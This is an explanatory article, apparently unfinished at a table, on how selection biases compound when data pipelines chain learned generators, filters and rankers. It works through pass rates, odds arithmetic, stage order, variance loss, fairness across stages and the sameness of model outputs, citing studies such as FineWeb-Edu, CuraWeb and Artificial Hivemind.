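# How selection biases compound in data pipelines that chain several learned models

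## What these pipelines are and how selection enters them

A data pipeline is the series of steps that turns raw material into training examples for an AI model. In work on large language models (LLMs), which power chatbots, learned models now carry out many of these steps. For example, one model writes text, another filters it, and a third ranks what is left so that only the highest-ranked text enters the dataset. Each step changes the make-up of the data, partly in ways its builders did not intend.

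Each step has one of three roles. A *generator* produces candidate texts, answers or images. A *filter*, which may be a model or a plain rule, keeps or discards each item without comparing it to the others. A *ranker* orders the candidates for the same place by score and keeps only the highest-scoring ones.

### One prompt, eight answers

Suppose a team is building instruction data, meaning prompts paired with good answers. One prompt is "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?" The generator produces eight answers, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. Two break off mid-sentence and one is in the wrong language, so the filter drops them. The ranker scores the other five. A chatty four-paragraph answer gets 8.1 and a correct two-sentence answer gets 7.4. The team keeps the long one and trains its next model on it. Practitioners call keeping the highest-scoring of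 n candidates *best-of-n*.

The scores usually come from a *reward model*, trained on preference judgements to give each response a number, or from an *LLM judge*, an ordinary language model prompted to score or compare outputs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes choosing prompts, sampling completions, ranking them with a reward model, and then training the starting model further on the top ones. It adds that the literature documents the details poorly, including how to choose the prompts and the reward model.

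The team wants something like a true answer that helps the person asking, and both kinds of score are *proxies*, or measurable stand-ins, for that. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) splits every selection method into a utility function, which gives each item a number, and a selection mechanism, which turns the numbers into decisions, for instance by a threshold. The utility function produces the proxy. One of the survey's examples is the likelihood that a text is a Wikipedia article.

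The *target distribution* is the mix of data that builders would choose if they could specify it directly. *Selection bias* is a systematic difference between that mix and the items kept, caused by how the pipeline selects them. For example, if the ranker gives long answers higher scores regardless of content, the dataset will contain more long answers than the builders wanted. The *pass rate* of a stage is the share of incoming items that it keeps. In the bread example, the pass rate is five in eight for the filter and one in five for the ranker.

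*Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives full counts for a chain of this shape. The task was to say whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or does not mention it, and to quote the evidence. Two generators, a small model in training and a larger helper, wrote 75,334 candidates for 7,191 contract questions. The filter dropped every candidate whose verdict differed from the recorded one. The ranker scored the rest by how exactly their quotations matched the contract, and one candidate per question went through. The final set held 6,938 examples.

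The ranker's leading candidates tied on 70.6% of the surviving questions, usually because every quotation was word-perfect. A fixed order then put the small model's answers first, and that model ended up with 80% of the dataset. Where the scores differed, the larger model supplied 76% of the winners. When Nayakanti and colleagues reran the selection and gave ties to whichever candidate had loaded first, the small model's share was 21.5%. The tie-break therefore decided which model wrote most of the data, and it lowered agreement with human-marked evidence by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

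The other 253 questions were dropped because no candidate matched the recorded verdict. Any pipeline that filters answers can also filter out prompts in this way. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), a paper on recommending products, describes a generator that answers each of 6,000 prompts eight times and a check that keeps the first valid answer with the correct item on top. For the smaller of the paper's two models, 1,940 prompts, about a third, produced such an answer. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), which samples 50 responses to each of 10,813 prompts, reports the same effect in safety training, where a prompt is dropped if none of its 50 responses is acceptable. The paper notes that the dropped prompts are hard for the current model and scorer, but not necessarily more hostile. They may well be the ones on which the model most needed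 training.

Some teams select prompts on purpose. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (2025) uses a model to write the prompts. One of its methods samples several responses to each prompt, scores them with a reward model, and uses the lowest score as the prompt's score. It then keeps the highest-scoring prompt in each batch, which favors prompts whose worst response still scores well.

### When the crawl is the generator

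Most of the text in a language model's first and longest training phase comes from the web. A crawl, rather than a generator model, supplies the candidate text, which is already slanted because it contains only what people put online and the crawler reached. Filters then do most of the selection.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes one such pipeline, which started from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Basic filters for adult sites, language and repetition left about 36 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Removing near-duplicates within each snapshot left 20 trillion, and further hand-written rules left the 15 trillion released as FineWeb. A learned filter for educational value then cut this to 1.3 trillion, the dataset FineWeb-Edu.

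A model can also rewrite the crawled documents, which puts a generator in the middle of the chain. *FineInstructions* (2026) turns web documents into pairs of instructions and answers, and a judge model then keeps the pairs it scores highly. Small models do most of this work, and they learned each step from examples that one large model, Llama-3.3 70B, produced.

### The model behind the classifier

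Many web pipelines contain a *quality classifier*, traditionally a filter trained to distinguish a reference set of "good" documents from ordinary web text. FineWeb-Edu replaced the reference set with an LLM's ratings. Anyone who looks only at the finished pipeline will miss that LLM, because it never processes most of the documents.

Penedo and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They prompted it to focus on primary and middle school level so that abstracts of research papers would not dominate the top ratings. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts Llama's rating from the output of a small embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers. They used 410,000 ratings to fit the formula and held back 50,000 to choose the best version. They could run this smaller classifier over all of FineWeb because it needed little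 compute, and they kept pages with a rounded score of 3 or more.

The classifier reached an F1 score of 82% on the held-out pages. F1 combines precision, the share of accepted pages that Llama had rated 3 or higher, with recall, the share of pages rated 3 or higher that the classifier accepted. The score measures how well the small classifier reproduces the large model's ratings, not whether those ratings were right. Any bias in Llama's ratings enters the classifier's training data as correct labels, and the classifier adds its own errors.

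In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), three human annotators rated each of 100 documents under the same instructions as Llama 3.1 70B, and their scores were 0.77 points lower on average than the model's. The sample consisted of the documents whose classifier scores changed most after a rewrite in the style of Wikipedia, so the gap on ordinary pages could be smaller. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) reports a result more favourable to LLM annotators. Six people labelled 1,150 documents between them, and each agreed more with two strong LLMs than with the other people.

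The two findings are compatible. People disagree about educational value in different directions, and much of that disagreement would average out across a large panel. An LLM can agree with each person more than other people do and still be biased in one direction, and that bias then applies to every page in the crawl.

Other teams have since reused the recipe with different raters. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, repeated it for a Japanese open-model project but replaced Llama with Qwen3-32B for licensing reasons. They also used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to rebuild a corpus of mathematical web pages that Llama 3.1 70B had originally selected and rewritten. The new version had 83 million documents averaging about 810 tokens, while the original had 69 million averaging 1,140. They could not reproduce every detail of the original, so the change of model may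 not explain all of the difference.

The classifier can also be given less of each document than the LLM whose ratings it learns from. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a German version of the recipe, the LLM rated up to the first 4,096 tokens of each document, while the small classifiers trained on those ratings processed only the first 1,024. A long page that improves after its opening could therefore get a high rating from the LLM but a low one from a classifier.

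### Why teams chain models

The most obvious reason to chain models is money. *LittleLearner* (2026), a project to train models only on what a child learns up to the fifth grade, estimated that having an LLM label all of FineWeb-Edu would cost about $46 million at the prices of Google's Gemini Flash. Its team labelled a subset and trained classifiers on that. Even small models differ greatly in speed. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) reported that classifying 100 billion tokens took 30 minutes with fastText, a very light classifier that works on words and short phrases, and 1,290 minutes with a 110-million-parameter neural network. The natural design is to run the cheapest models first and the expensive ones only on what is left.

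Stages also catch different faults. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes selecting programming tasks whose tests fail before the correct fix and pass after it. An LLM judge then examined 17,861 tasks that had passed this check. It rejected 30% as too loose, meaning roughly that a poor fix could also pass, and rewrote the descriptions of another 16%. Running the tests on the known fix could not have revealed these faults.

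Adding a second model does not always remove more data, though. Gowtham and colleagues kept a page if either of two fastText classifiers accepted it. With this and gentler rules upstream, they kept 50 billion tokens of one snapshot, while the established DCLM pipeline kept 40 billion. One of the classifiers had been trained to pick pages that resemble the practice questions of nine benchmarks, and the team tuned the cut-offs using scores on those benchmarks. Some of the improvement they report therefore comes from selecting data to suit the benchmarks.

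### How much survives

*CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, gives counts for almost every stage of a current web pipeline.

| Stage | Documents left (billions) | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted pages | 184.9 | – |
| Removal of exact duplicates | 41.4 | 22% |
| List of blocked sites | 39.1 | 94% |
| Hand-written rules | 34.2 | 87% |
| Learned quality filter | 23.2 | 68% |
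| Removal of near-copies | 7.97 | 34% |
| Removal of pages with the same meaning | 6.42 | 81% |

About 3.5% of the documents remain at the end of the table, before a value filter and weighted sampling. Most of the reduction comes from removing duplicates, and its size is a poor measure of bias. Pages on science, technology, engineering and mathematics made up 19.7% of the data after the hand-written rules and 19.5% at the end of the table, even though the steps in between removed four fifths of the documents. The value filter then raised their share to 30.5%. Li and colleagues warn that the same bias compounds from stage to stage in conventional pipelines. They built their own pipeline to prevent this, and its spread of topics hardly narrowed before the value filter.

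CuraWeb also has a hidden model. GPT-4o labelled 500,000 documents, and a 300-million-parameter model learned from those labels. That model's outputs guide the quality filter, the value filter and the final sampling, and determine which pages may skip the hand-written rules.

Instruction data loses less per stage. For LLM-jp-4, Liu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b write answers and then grade them from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, and they kept only those with full marks on all five. At the generator's highest reasoning setting, 95,585 samples passed from 105,120 prompts in a general collection, and 31,363 passed from 50,000 mathematics prompts. The filter thus reduced the share of mathematics in the pool. The team then corrected the imbalance between sources by setting the amount from each by hand, but this could not restore the particular problems whose answers had failed.

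A pass rate depends on the judge as much as on the cut-off, so requiring full marks may be less strict than it sounds. *Bagpiper* (2026), a paper on audio models, reports scoring one pool with two judges and keeping everything with an average score above 3. With a large Qwen3 model as the judge, 75% of the pool passed, while all of it passed with gpt-oss-120b, the judge used for LLM-jp-4, because nearly all of gpt-oss-120b's scores were close to the maximum.

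### Intended and unintended selection

A rule that removes spam, which is intended selection, can easily also remove a dialect, which is unintended, because both look unlike edited prose. Li and colleagues describe a common rule that discards pages with too small a share of alphabetic characters. It is meant to remove garbled text, but it also removes pages full of formulas. With the usual thresholds, the standard set of rules would have kept 12.7 billion of their 39.1 billion documents, while their revised set kept 34.2 billion.

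FineWeb-Edu shows how hard it can be to say which kind of selection has taken place. Penedo and colleagues trained identical models on FineWeb and on its educational subset. The subset raised scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. The model trained on the subset was also worse at predicting tweets in African American English, posts on Reddit and posts on 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. Many builders would be glad to lose the 4chan posts and sorry to lose the dialect, but the classifier has one score and one cut-off for both. (What else such classifiers discard is a large subject of its own.)

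Whether this narrowing is harmful depends on the target. The subset is closer than the full crawl to the target distribution for a model that will only answer school science questions, but further from it for a chatbot that must understand whoever writes to it. Variety also matters if the model will later generate training data, because repeated training on model output can reduce that variety, a process known as model collapse. Albalak and colleagues observe that targets range from the well defined, such as a particular language, to the quite ambiguous, such as "high-quality" data. When the target is ambiguous, two people can look at the same kept documents and disagree about whether the selection is biased.

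Selection bias can enter even when a filter's target is clear. LittleLearner's target is unusually explicit, and on two test collections its filters let through almost nothing above the fifth-grade level. They also kept only 35% to 42% of the suitable documents, a loss the team accepted in exchange for a sharp boundary. This loss only makes the dataset smaller if the kept documents resemble the discarded ones, but it biases the dataset if the filters let through stories more readily than science lessons. The pass rate alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

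## How to calculate the combined effect of several stages

A filter that passes a larger share of stories than of science lessons changes the mix of data that every later stage receives. The combined effect therefore depends on how each stage's pass rate differs between kinds of items.

### The multiplication rule

Let p(x) be the share of items of kind x in the generator's output. Suppose the filter keeps a fraction a(x) of that kind and a fraction A of all items together, so that A is its pass rate. Kind x then makes up p(x) × a(x)/A of what is left. The factor a(x)/A is the filter's *selection weight* for x, meaning how many times more or less common that kind becomes. The ranker does the same to the filter's output. Writing w₁ and w₂ for the two weights gives

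final share of x = p(x) × w₁(x) × w₂(x)

with one more factor for each further stage. For a quality that varies continuously, such as length, a density replaces the share. Papers often use the sign ∝, "proportional to", and leave out the division by A, which is the same for every item. *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (2026), for example, describes the data its robots effectively learn from as q(x) ∝ p(x)w(x).

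The rule is exact as long as each weight describes what a stage does to the items that reach it. A ranker may treat a group's raw output differently from the part that passed a filter, so multiplying weights from separate tests of each stage can give the wrong answer.

The robot paper also keeps every item's weight within a fixed range, which limits how far the data can drift. If the range is 0.5 to 2, no kind of item can become more than four times as common, or less than a quarter as common, in one stage. Two such stages in a row could still change a frequency sixteenfold. An ordinary filter doesn't guarantee any such limit, because it gives discarded items a weight of zero. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026), a paper on steering generators with reward scores, notes that reweighting cannot add anything the starting distribution never produces.

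### A worked example

Suppose a group of items, such as answers in a regional dialect, makes up 20% of the target distribution but 12% of the generator's output. The filter passes 30% of the group and 45% of everything else. The ranker then keeps 15% of the group's remaining items and 25% of the other remaining items. These rates give the following counts for 100,000 generated items.

| | Group | Everything else | Group's share | Group's odds |
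|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | – | – | 20% | 0.250 |
| Generated | 12,000 | 88,000 | 12% | 0.136 |
| After the filter | 3,600 | 39,600 | 8.3% | 0.091 |
| After the ranker | 540 | 9,900 | 5.2% | 0.055 |

The group ends with about a quarter of its intended share, though no single stage looks extreme. The filter lowers the share by less than four percentage points and the ranker by about three, so someone who checked only one of them might well let it pass.

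The last column gives the group's *odds*, its share divided by the share of everything else. Odds make the arithmetic easier because each stage multiplies them by a single factor. The generator multiplies the target odds of 0.25 by 0.545, the filter multiplies the result by 30/45, or 0.667, and the ranker multiplies that by 15/25, or 0.6. The product of the three factors is 0.218, so the final odds are 0.25 × 0.218, or 0.055.

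Selection weights give the same answer but are less convenient, because they depend on the size of the group. Here the filter's weight for the group is 0.69, which is the group's pass rate of 30% divided by the overall pass rate of 43.2%. If the group had made up half of the pool, the same two pass rates would have given an overall rate of 37.5% and a weight of 0.8. The filter multiplies the odds by 0.667 in both cases.

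Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. In natural logarithms, the generator contributes −0.606, the filter −0.405 and the ranker −0.511, for a total of −1.522. The generator caused the largest reduction on this scale, but comparing the three numbers isn't enough to attribute the total properly, because the filter's and ranker's values depend on the stages before them.

With these pass rates, the group would have to make up 38.5% of the generator's output for its final share to be 20%.

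In a longer chain, a smaller bias at each stage is enough to produce a large combined effect. A stage that multiplies a group's odds by 0.8 reduces a 20% share to 16.7%, which many teams would overlook. Five such stages reduce it to 7.6%. If the same selection also acts on each new round of generated data, the factor is applied again every round, and *SIFR* (2026) derives that relative frequencies then grow exponentially with the number of rounds.

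### When biases add, overlap or cancel

Two stages that each look biased when tested alone may or may not compound. It depends on why they reject what they reject.

Suppose a simple filter drops informally written text, and 40% of the same 12% group's text is formal, against 60% of everything else. The filter multiplies the group's odds by 2/3, which lowers its share from 12% to 8.3%. The table shows three stages that could come next. Within each group, citing a source and giving a first-hand example are both unrelated to formality.

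| Next stage keeps only | Share of the group / of the rest with that trait, before filtering | Factor on survivors | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that cites a source | 40% / 60% | 0.67 | 5.7% |
| Formal text | 40% / 60% | 1 | 8.3% |
| Text with a first-hand example | 60% / 40% | 1.5 | 12% |

With the source check, the biases add in full on the log-odds scale, because the two stages reject the group's text for separate reasons. Another formality check has no effect, because all the text that reaches it is already formal, but it would look exactly as biased as the source check if tested alone on the generator's raw output. Real stages usually fall between these two cases.

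The preference for first-hand examples cancels the filter's effect on the group's share, returning it to 12% of the data, but the group's texts are now much less varied. Only 24% of its original texts survive both stages, and all of those are formal and contain an example. A dashboard that tracked only the group's share would miss this loss of variety.

### Why the order of stages can matter

If every stage uses a fixed threshold, the order of the stages does not affect the final set, because an item must clear every threshold and whether it does depends only on its own scores. The order affects only how much computation the pipeline needs and how much each stage appears to remove.

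A rule that keeps a set proportion of the items depends on which items are present. Four answers are enough to show this.

| Answer | Accuracy | Style |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 3 |

Suppose each stage keeps the better half of what it receives. If the accuracy stage runs first, it keeps A and B, and the style stage then keeps A. If the style stage runs first, it keeps C and D, and the accuracy stage then keeps C. With a fixed threshold of 2 on both scores, A and C would survive in either order.

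In a large pool, this effect disappears when the two scores are unrelated. When they are positively correlated, the later score gets the stricter cut. Suppose two scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. If the first rule keeps the top 10% on one score, the survivors also tend to score high on the other. A second rule that keeps the top 10% of those survivors therefore sets its cutoff at a level that only about 2% of the original pool reached. Reversing the order swaps which score gets the 10% cut and which gets the 2% cut.

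Both kinds of rule are common. *Long-term comparison between index selection and optimal independent culling in plant breeding* notes that breeders set minimum standards either at a specific value or by the selection intensity they want. For web text, *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) lists the fraction of documents to keep among the inputs to filtering with a quality classifier.

*Gaperon* (2025), a project to train English and French language models, filtered 4.7 trillion tokens of English web text using a quality label and then a percentage rule. Its team first kept the documents that a classifier had labelled "high" quality, about 1.9 trillion tokens, and then kept the top 10% of documents by score, 651 billion tokens. The second step kept about a third of the tokens left after the first, which suggests that the team calculated the 10% over the whole original collection. A percentage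 rule applied this way behaves like a fixed threshold, because the earlier stage cannot change its cut-off.

A fixed threshold depends on the scale of the rater that produced the scores. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) trained small classifiers to predict the educational-quality ratings of three LLMs. The classifiers ranked documents in nearly the same order, with rank correlations above 0.87, but those trained on Gemma's ratings consistently gave higher scores than those trained on Mistral's, which in turn scored higher than those trained on Llama's. The paper concludes that absolute thresholds, such as a score of 3, are not generally valid without extensive testing. Keeping a fixed percentage of documents avoids this problem but makes the result depend on the order of the stages, unless the team computes the percentages on a fixed reference pool.

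The result of removing duplicates also depends on what else is in the pool. Suppose a page has two near-copies, one clean and one full of advertising. If deduplication runs first and keeps the cluttered copy, a later quality filter discards it and the page is lost, whereas running the filter first would preserve the clean copy. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extended the FineWeb pipeline to many languages, moved deduplication from its usual place at the end to the start so that the team could test many filters and see the result of each without later deduplication changing it.

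Whether best-of-n keeps an answer depends on the other answers to the same prompt. In the bread example, if the ranker had run first and given the top score to the answer in the wrong language, the filter would have dropped that answer, leaving the prompt with no answer.

### How a cut-off reduces variety

Selection also narrows the spread of scores. If the scores are normally distributed, the variance among items above a cut-off is (1 − k) times the original variance, where k = i(i − x). Here x is the cut-off and i is the average score of the items above it, both measured in standard deviations from the original mean.

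Keeping the top 10% requires a cut-off of 1.28. The items above it have an average score of 1.75, so k is 0.83 and about 17% of the score's variance remains. The formula is standard in animal breeding, where *Response to genomic selection* (Van Grevenhof, Van Arendonk and Bijma, 2012) gives 0.7 to 0.9 as the usual range for k.

Selection also reduces the variance of traits that nobody selected for, if they are correlated with the score. If the cut removes a fraction k of the score's variance, a trait with a correlation of ρ keeps a fraction 1 − ρ²k of its own variance, because the score accounts for only ρ² of that variance and the cut doesn't affect the rest. With ρ = 0.5 and k ≈ 0.84, the trait keeps 79% of its variance.

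| Share kept | Variance left in the score | Variance left in a trait correlated 0.5 | Shift in that trait's average, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36% | 84% | 0.40 |
| 10% | 17% | 79% | 0.88 |
| 5% | 14% | 78% | 1.03 |
| 1% | 10% | 77% | 1.33 |

The mildest cut in the table, which keeps the top half, causes most of the reduction in the trait's variance. Tightening the cut to the top 1% reduces the variance little further, but it more than triples the shift in the trait's average. If the score is a judge's rating and the trait is answer length, a stricter cut mainly makes the selected answers longer rather than more alike in length.

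A second stage reduces the trait's variance again, by an amount that depends on how much its score overlaps with the first stage's. Suppose two unrelated scores each have a correlation of 0.5 with length, and the pipeline keeps the top 10% on one score, then the top 10% of what remains on the other. Each cut removes 21% of the original variance in length, leaving 58% after both. If both stages use the same score, the two cuts are equivalent to keeping the top 1% on that score, which leaves 77% of the variance.

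In animal breeding, each generation reshuffles the parents' genes, which restores some of the variance lost to selection. Under continued selection, the variance therefore settles at a lower level instead of shrinking towards zero. In an example from Van Grevenhof and colleagues, with 5% of the animals selected, the variance of the predicted breeding values settles at 54% of its starting level. A fixed pool of documents has no such source of new variance between filters.

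The formula is only an approximation once a chain has several related scores. Truncating a normal distribution makes it non-normal, and *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection* warns that scores may not be normally distributed after the first stage. With real data, it is safer to count the items that pass than to rely on the formula.

The spread of scores within a group also matters, even if its average is the same as everyone else's. Suppose a judge is less consistent on dialect text, so that those scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1. At a strict cut-off of 2, about 9.1% of the dialect texts pass, compared with 2.3% of the others, but many of the extra dialect texts may pass because of scoring errors. At a lenient cut-off of −1, 75% of the dialect texts pass, compared with 84% of the others. *On Fair Selection in the Presence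 of Implicit Variance* (2020) finds this reversal in selection that ignores group membership, both with one stage and at the first of two stages. A lenient filter can therefore reduce a group's share while a strict ranker increases it, even when neither scores the group lower on average.

### Why good qualities can look opposed among survivors

Selecting on two qualities together can make them appear to conflict, an effect called Berkson's paradox. Suppose that accuracy and clarity are unrelated in a generator's answers, and that a filter adds the two scores and keeps the top 10% of totals. An answer that is middling on one quality passes only if it scores very high on the other. If both scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the correlation between them among the answers the filter keeps is about −0.71.

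*Emerging issues in genomic selection*, a review of animal breeding, repeats a simple demonstration that selection can create a negative association between two good genes, even when the type with both does best. Four types, which have neither gene, only the first, only the second, or both, start out equally common. Selection multiplies their frequencies by 1 − s, 1, 1 and 1 + s, respectively. The usual measure of association between the genes then falls from 0 to −s²/16.

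Selection can make two unrelated scores negatively related, depending on how the rule combines them. The scores stay unrelated among accepted items if each item must pass separate thresholds for accuracy and clarity. They become negatively related if the rule selects on their sum, or if it accepts an item that passes either of two tests, as Gowtham and colleagues did with their two classifiers.

Because of this new relationship, a ranker that rewards clarity tends to pick the less accurate answers among those that pass the summed filter, though it would have had no effect on accuracy in the generator's raw output. Testing the ranker on raw answers, or testing the filter, would not reveal this bias. Anyone who studies only the finished dataset might also wrongly conclude that the generator has to trade accuracy for clarity.

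### What happens when each stage is fair on its own

Treating groups equally at every stage preserves their shares of the data, which is not quite what a data team needs. If every stage passes the group in the worked example at the same rate as everything else, the group stays at 12%. To bring it to 20%, some stage would have to favor it by a factor of 1.83 in odds. Researchers have studied equal treatment mostly for decisions about people, such as who gets an interview and then a job, but the same algebra applies to documents.

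In *Fair Pipelines*, Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017) proved that fairness factors multiply across stages. They start from equal opportunity, which requires qualified people from both groups to pass at the same rate, but allow one group a deliberate advantage. If qualified minority applicants get interviews at 1 + ε times the rate of qualified majority applicants, and those interviewed get jobs at 1 + δ times the majority's rate, then qualified minority applicants are hired at (1 + ε)(1 + δ) times the majority's rate overall. The proof applies the multiplication rule of probability to qualified applicants.

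In their example, 90 majority and 10 minority applicants compete for 20 interviews and 2 jobs. If the minority's selection rate is three times the majority's at the interview stage and equal to it at the hiring stage, 15 majority and 5 minority applicants get interviews, and the expected number of minority hires is 0.5. If the rate is tripled at the hiring stage instead, 18 majority and 2 minority applicants get interviews, but the expected number of minority hires is still 0.5. If the minority's rate is three times the majority's at one stage and a third of it at the other, the expected number is 0.2, which is 10% of the jobs and matches the minority's share of applicants.

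The proof assumes that both stages are fair to people who are qualified for the *job*. An interview stage may instead be fair to people with good résumés, and some people who would do the job well have poor ones. Data filters have the same problem. Suppose a filter passes 90% of each group's well-formatted answers and rejects everything else. If 50% of one group's correct answers are well formatted and 80% of the other's are, the filter passes 45% of the first group's correct answers and 72% of the second's. It treats well-formatted answers from both groups equally, but it is biased by the builders' standard, which is correctness. Bower and colleagues add that a later stage cannot always correct this bias, because it can only choose from the people who are left.

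*The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection* (Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues, 2019) proves that a chain that is fair at every stage is fair overall. This doesn't contradict *Fair Pipelines*, because the proof uses one definition of a good candidate throughout, while the failure in *Fair Pipelines* arises when the definition changes between stages.

Requiring fairness at every stage can lower precision, the share of selected candidates who are good. A selector that only has to be fair at the end can select unfairly at an early stage, when it has less information, and correct for this later. Emelianov and colleagues define the price of local fairness as the best precision achievable with fairness required only at the end, divided by the best achievable with fairness required at every stage. They prove that this ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the share of candidates finally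 selected, or 1 divided by the share of good candidates, whichever is smaller. If 30% are selected, the first limit is about 3.3.

On three public datasets about income, reoffending and credit, requiring fairness at every stage instead of only at the end reduced precision by a factor of up to 1.6, which would mean, for instance, a precision of 50% instead of 80%. The reduction tended to be larger when the selector learned a candidate's group only at the second stage. Requiring fairness only at the end also had a drawback, since first-stage pass rates then differed between groups by up to 0.6. The results are for ideal selectors that know all the relevant probabilities, on data that the team split into stages artificially. They show that the trade-off can be large, but not how large it is in a working pipeline.

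Rankers raise a further difficulty because they compare items with one another. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) studies a company that picks a team and later promotes the team's best performer. Even if similar people have equal chances of joining a team and promotion is fair within each team, minority candidates will rarely be promoted if the company nearly always places them beside a stronger majority colleague. The paper proves that such unfairness can be arbitrarily large with only two stages, and that auditing the stages naively does not reveal it. Best-of-n has the same structure. If a small model's answers are always ranked against a larger model's, a perfectly fair ranker may discard nearly all of them, including ones that would have beaten other small-model answers.

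Selection for one purpose can also affect selection for another. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) shows this for advertisers competing to reach the same people. The same can happen with documents. Suppose a mathematics dataset takes 60% of one kind of page and 20% of another, and a general dataset then accepts half of whatever remains. Although its own filter treats both kinds equally, the general dataset ends up with 20% of the first kind and 40% of the second. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components individually cannot safely establish whether a system is fair, partly because components that look unfair can combine into a fair system.

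The remaining option is to correct the mix at one stage. In the worked example, a team could raise the group to 20% of the filter's output, but the ranker would then cut it to 13% if it still multiplied the odds by 0.6. The group's final share could well be lower than that, because reaching 20% means accepting items from the group that the filter scored lower, and a ranker that favors similar items will score them lower too.

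In *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025) prove that the effect of a shortlist with equal numbers of men and women depends on how closely the hiring manager's scores match the screening scores. They assume more male applicants than female, equal ability and an unbiased hiring manager. If the two sets of scores are unrelated, half of those hired are women. The more closely the scores match, the fewer women are hired, and if they match perfectly, the balanced shortlist has no effect. Similar stages therefore overlap in their biases, but they also undo each other's corrections. The paper also shows that, within a range of correlations, similar stages choose worse candidates because the second score repeats much of what the first measured.

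They then estimated the correlation from about 800,000 applications to eight US technology companies and found that it averaged 0.43. In simulations of postings where women were a minority of applicants, they made up 31% of applicants, 50% of the balanced shortlist and 41% of the finalists. In engineering and technical jobs, they made up only 36% of the finalists. The proof does not depend on the exact percentages, which are uncertain because the companies had not actually used balanced shortlists and the managers' scores came from a model that predicted their decisions only moderately well.

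## What generator models leave out

Selection cannot add a kind of answer that the generator never writes, and there is a limit to how much more common it can make a rare one. A chain that keeps a fraction f of its candidates can make a kind at most 1/f times as common, even if it keeps every example. In the bread example, the team kept one answer in eight. Suppose that one in 200 of the generator's answers uses an analogy. A ranker that always put analogies first would raise their share only from 0.5% to 3.9%, because 96.1% of prompts would have no analogy among their eight candidates. The team would need about 140 candidates per prompt for an even chance of getting one. If only one candidate contains an analogy, the ranker has to pick it even if it is inaccurate.

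### Repetition within a model and similarity between models

A pool of generated text can lack variety because one model keeps giving nearly the same answer, or because different models give the same answer. Adding a second generator helps only if it tends to give different answers from the first.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured both problems. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had made to GPT-4 and chose 100 for testing. They ran more than 70 models and described 25 in detail. Each model answered every request 50 times, at sampling settings that allowed a lot of randomness. They used an embedding model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, then compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated texts.

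In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both used the phrase "sleek, without compromising" when describing a range of iPhone cases. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p, a way of picking words that adjusts to the model's confidence, with a much higher temperature (the setting that controls randomness). The share of cases above 0.8 fell from 79% to 61%, but most of the repetition remained.

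How worrying these scores are depends on the baseline. Random pairs of answers from the whole collection, mostly to different prompts, scored between 0.1 and 0.2. But two answers to the same prompt share a topic and often a format, so they can score high even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20% to 32% of same-prompt pairs with different ideas score above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often. The models seem to converge, but less than the raw scores suggest.

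The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time". On a chart, the answers formed two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues checked 2,150 answers from 43 of the original study's models and found that 90.2% used a river and 3.3% used weaving. Many rarer images made up the rest. When they tried twelve topics on newer models, time was also among the topics with the least varied answers.

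A ranker could favor the rarer images when they appear, but it would often have none to choose from. If a pipeline drew eight of those 2,150 answers at random, all eight would use the river about 44% of the time.

Neither team compared the models with people. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a paper on legal judgments, describes a study by Wenger and Kenett that made this comparison using standard creativity tasks. The models' answers were much more alike than people's, even after the researchers allowed for differences in the structure of the answers.

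### Where the sameness comes from

Chatbots go through several rounds of training. *Pretraining* on a huge body of text produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. *Instruction tuning* then trains the base model on example requests and answers, and *preference tuning* trains it on answers ranked from better to worse. Many researchers blame these later rounds for the loss of variety.

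*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) traced the problem back through these rounds by giving the same 100 prompts to four open models at each stage and calculating the average similarity among 50 answers to each prompt. The last column shows the results after a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

| Model | After instruction tuning | After preference tuning | Final model |
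|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

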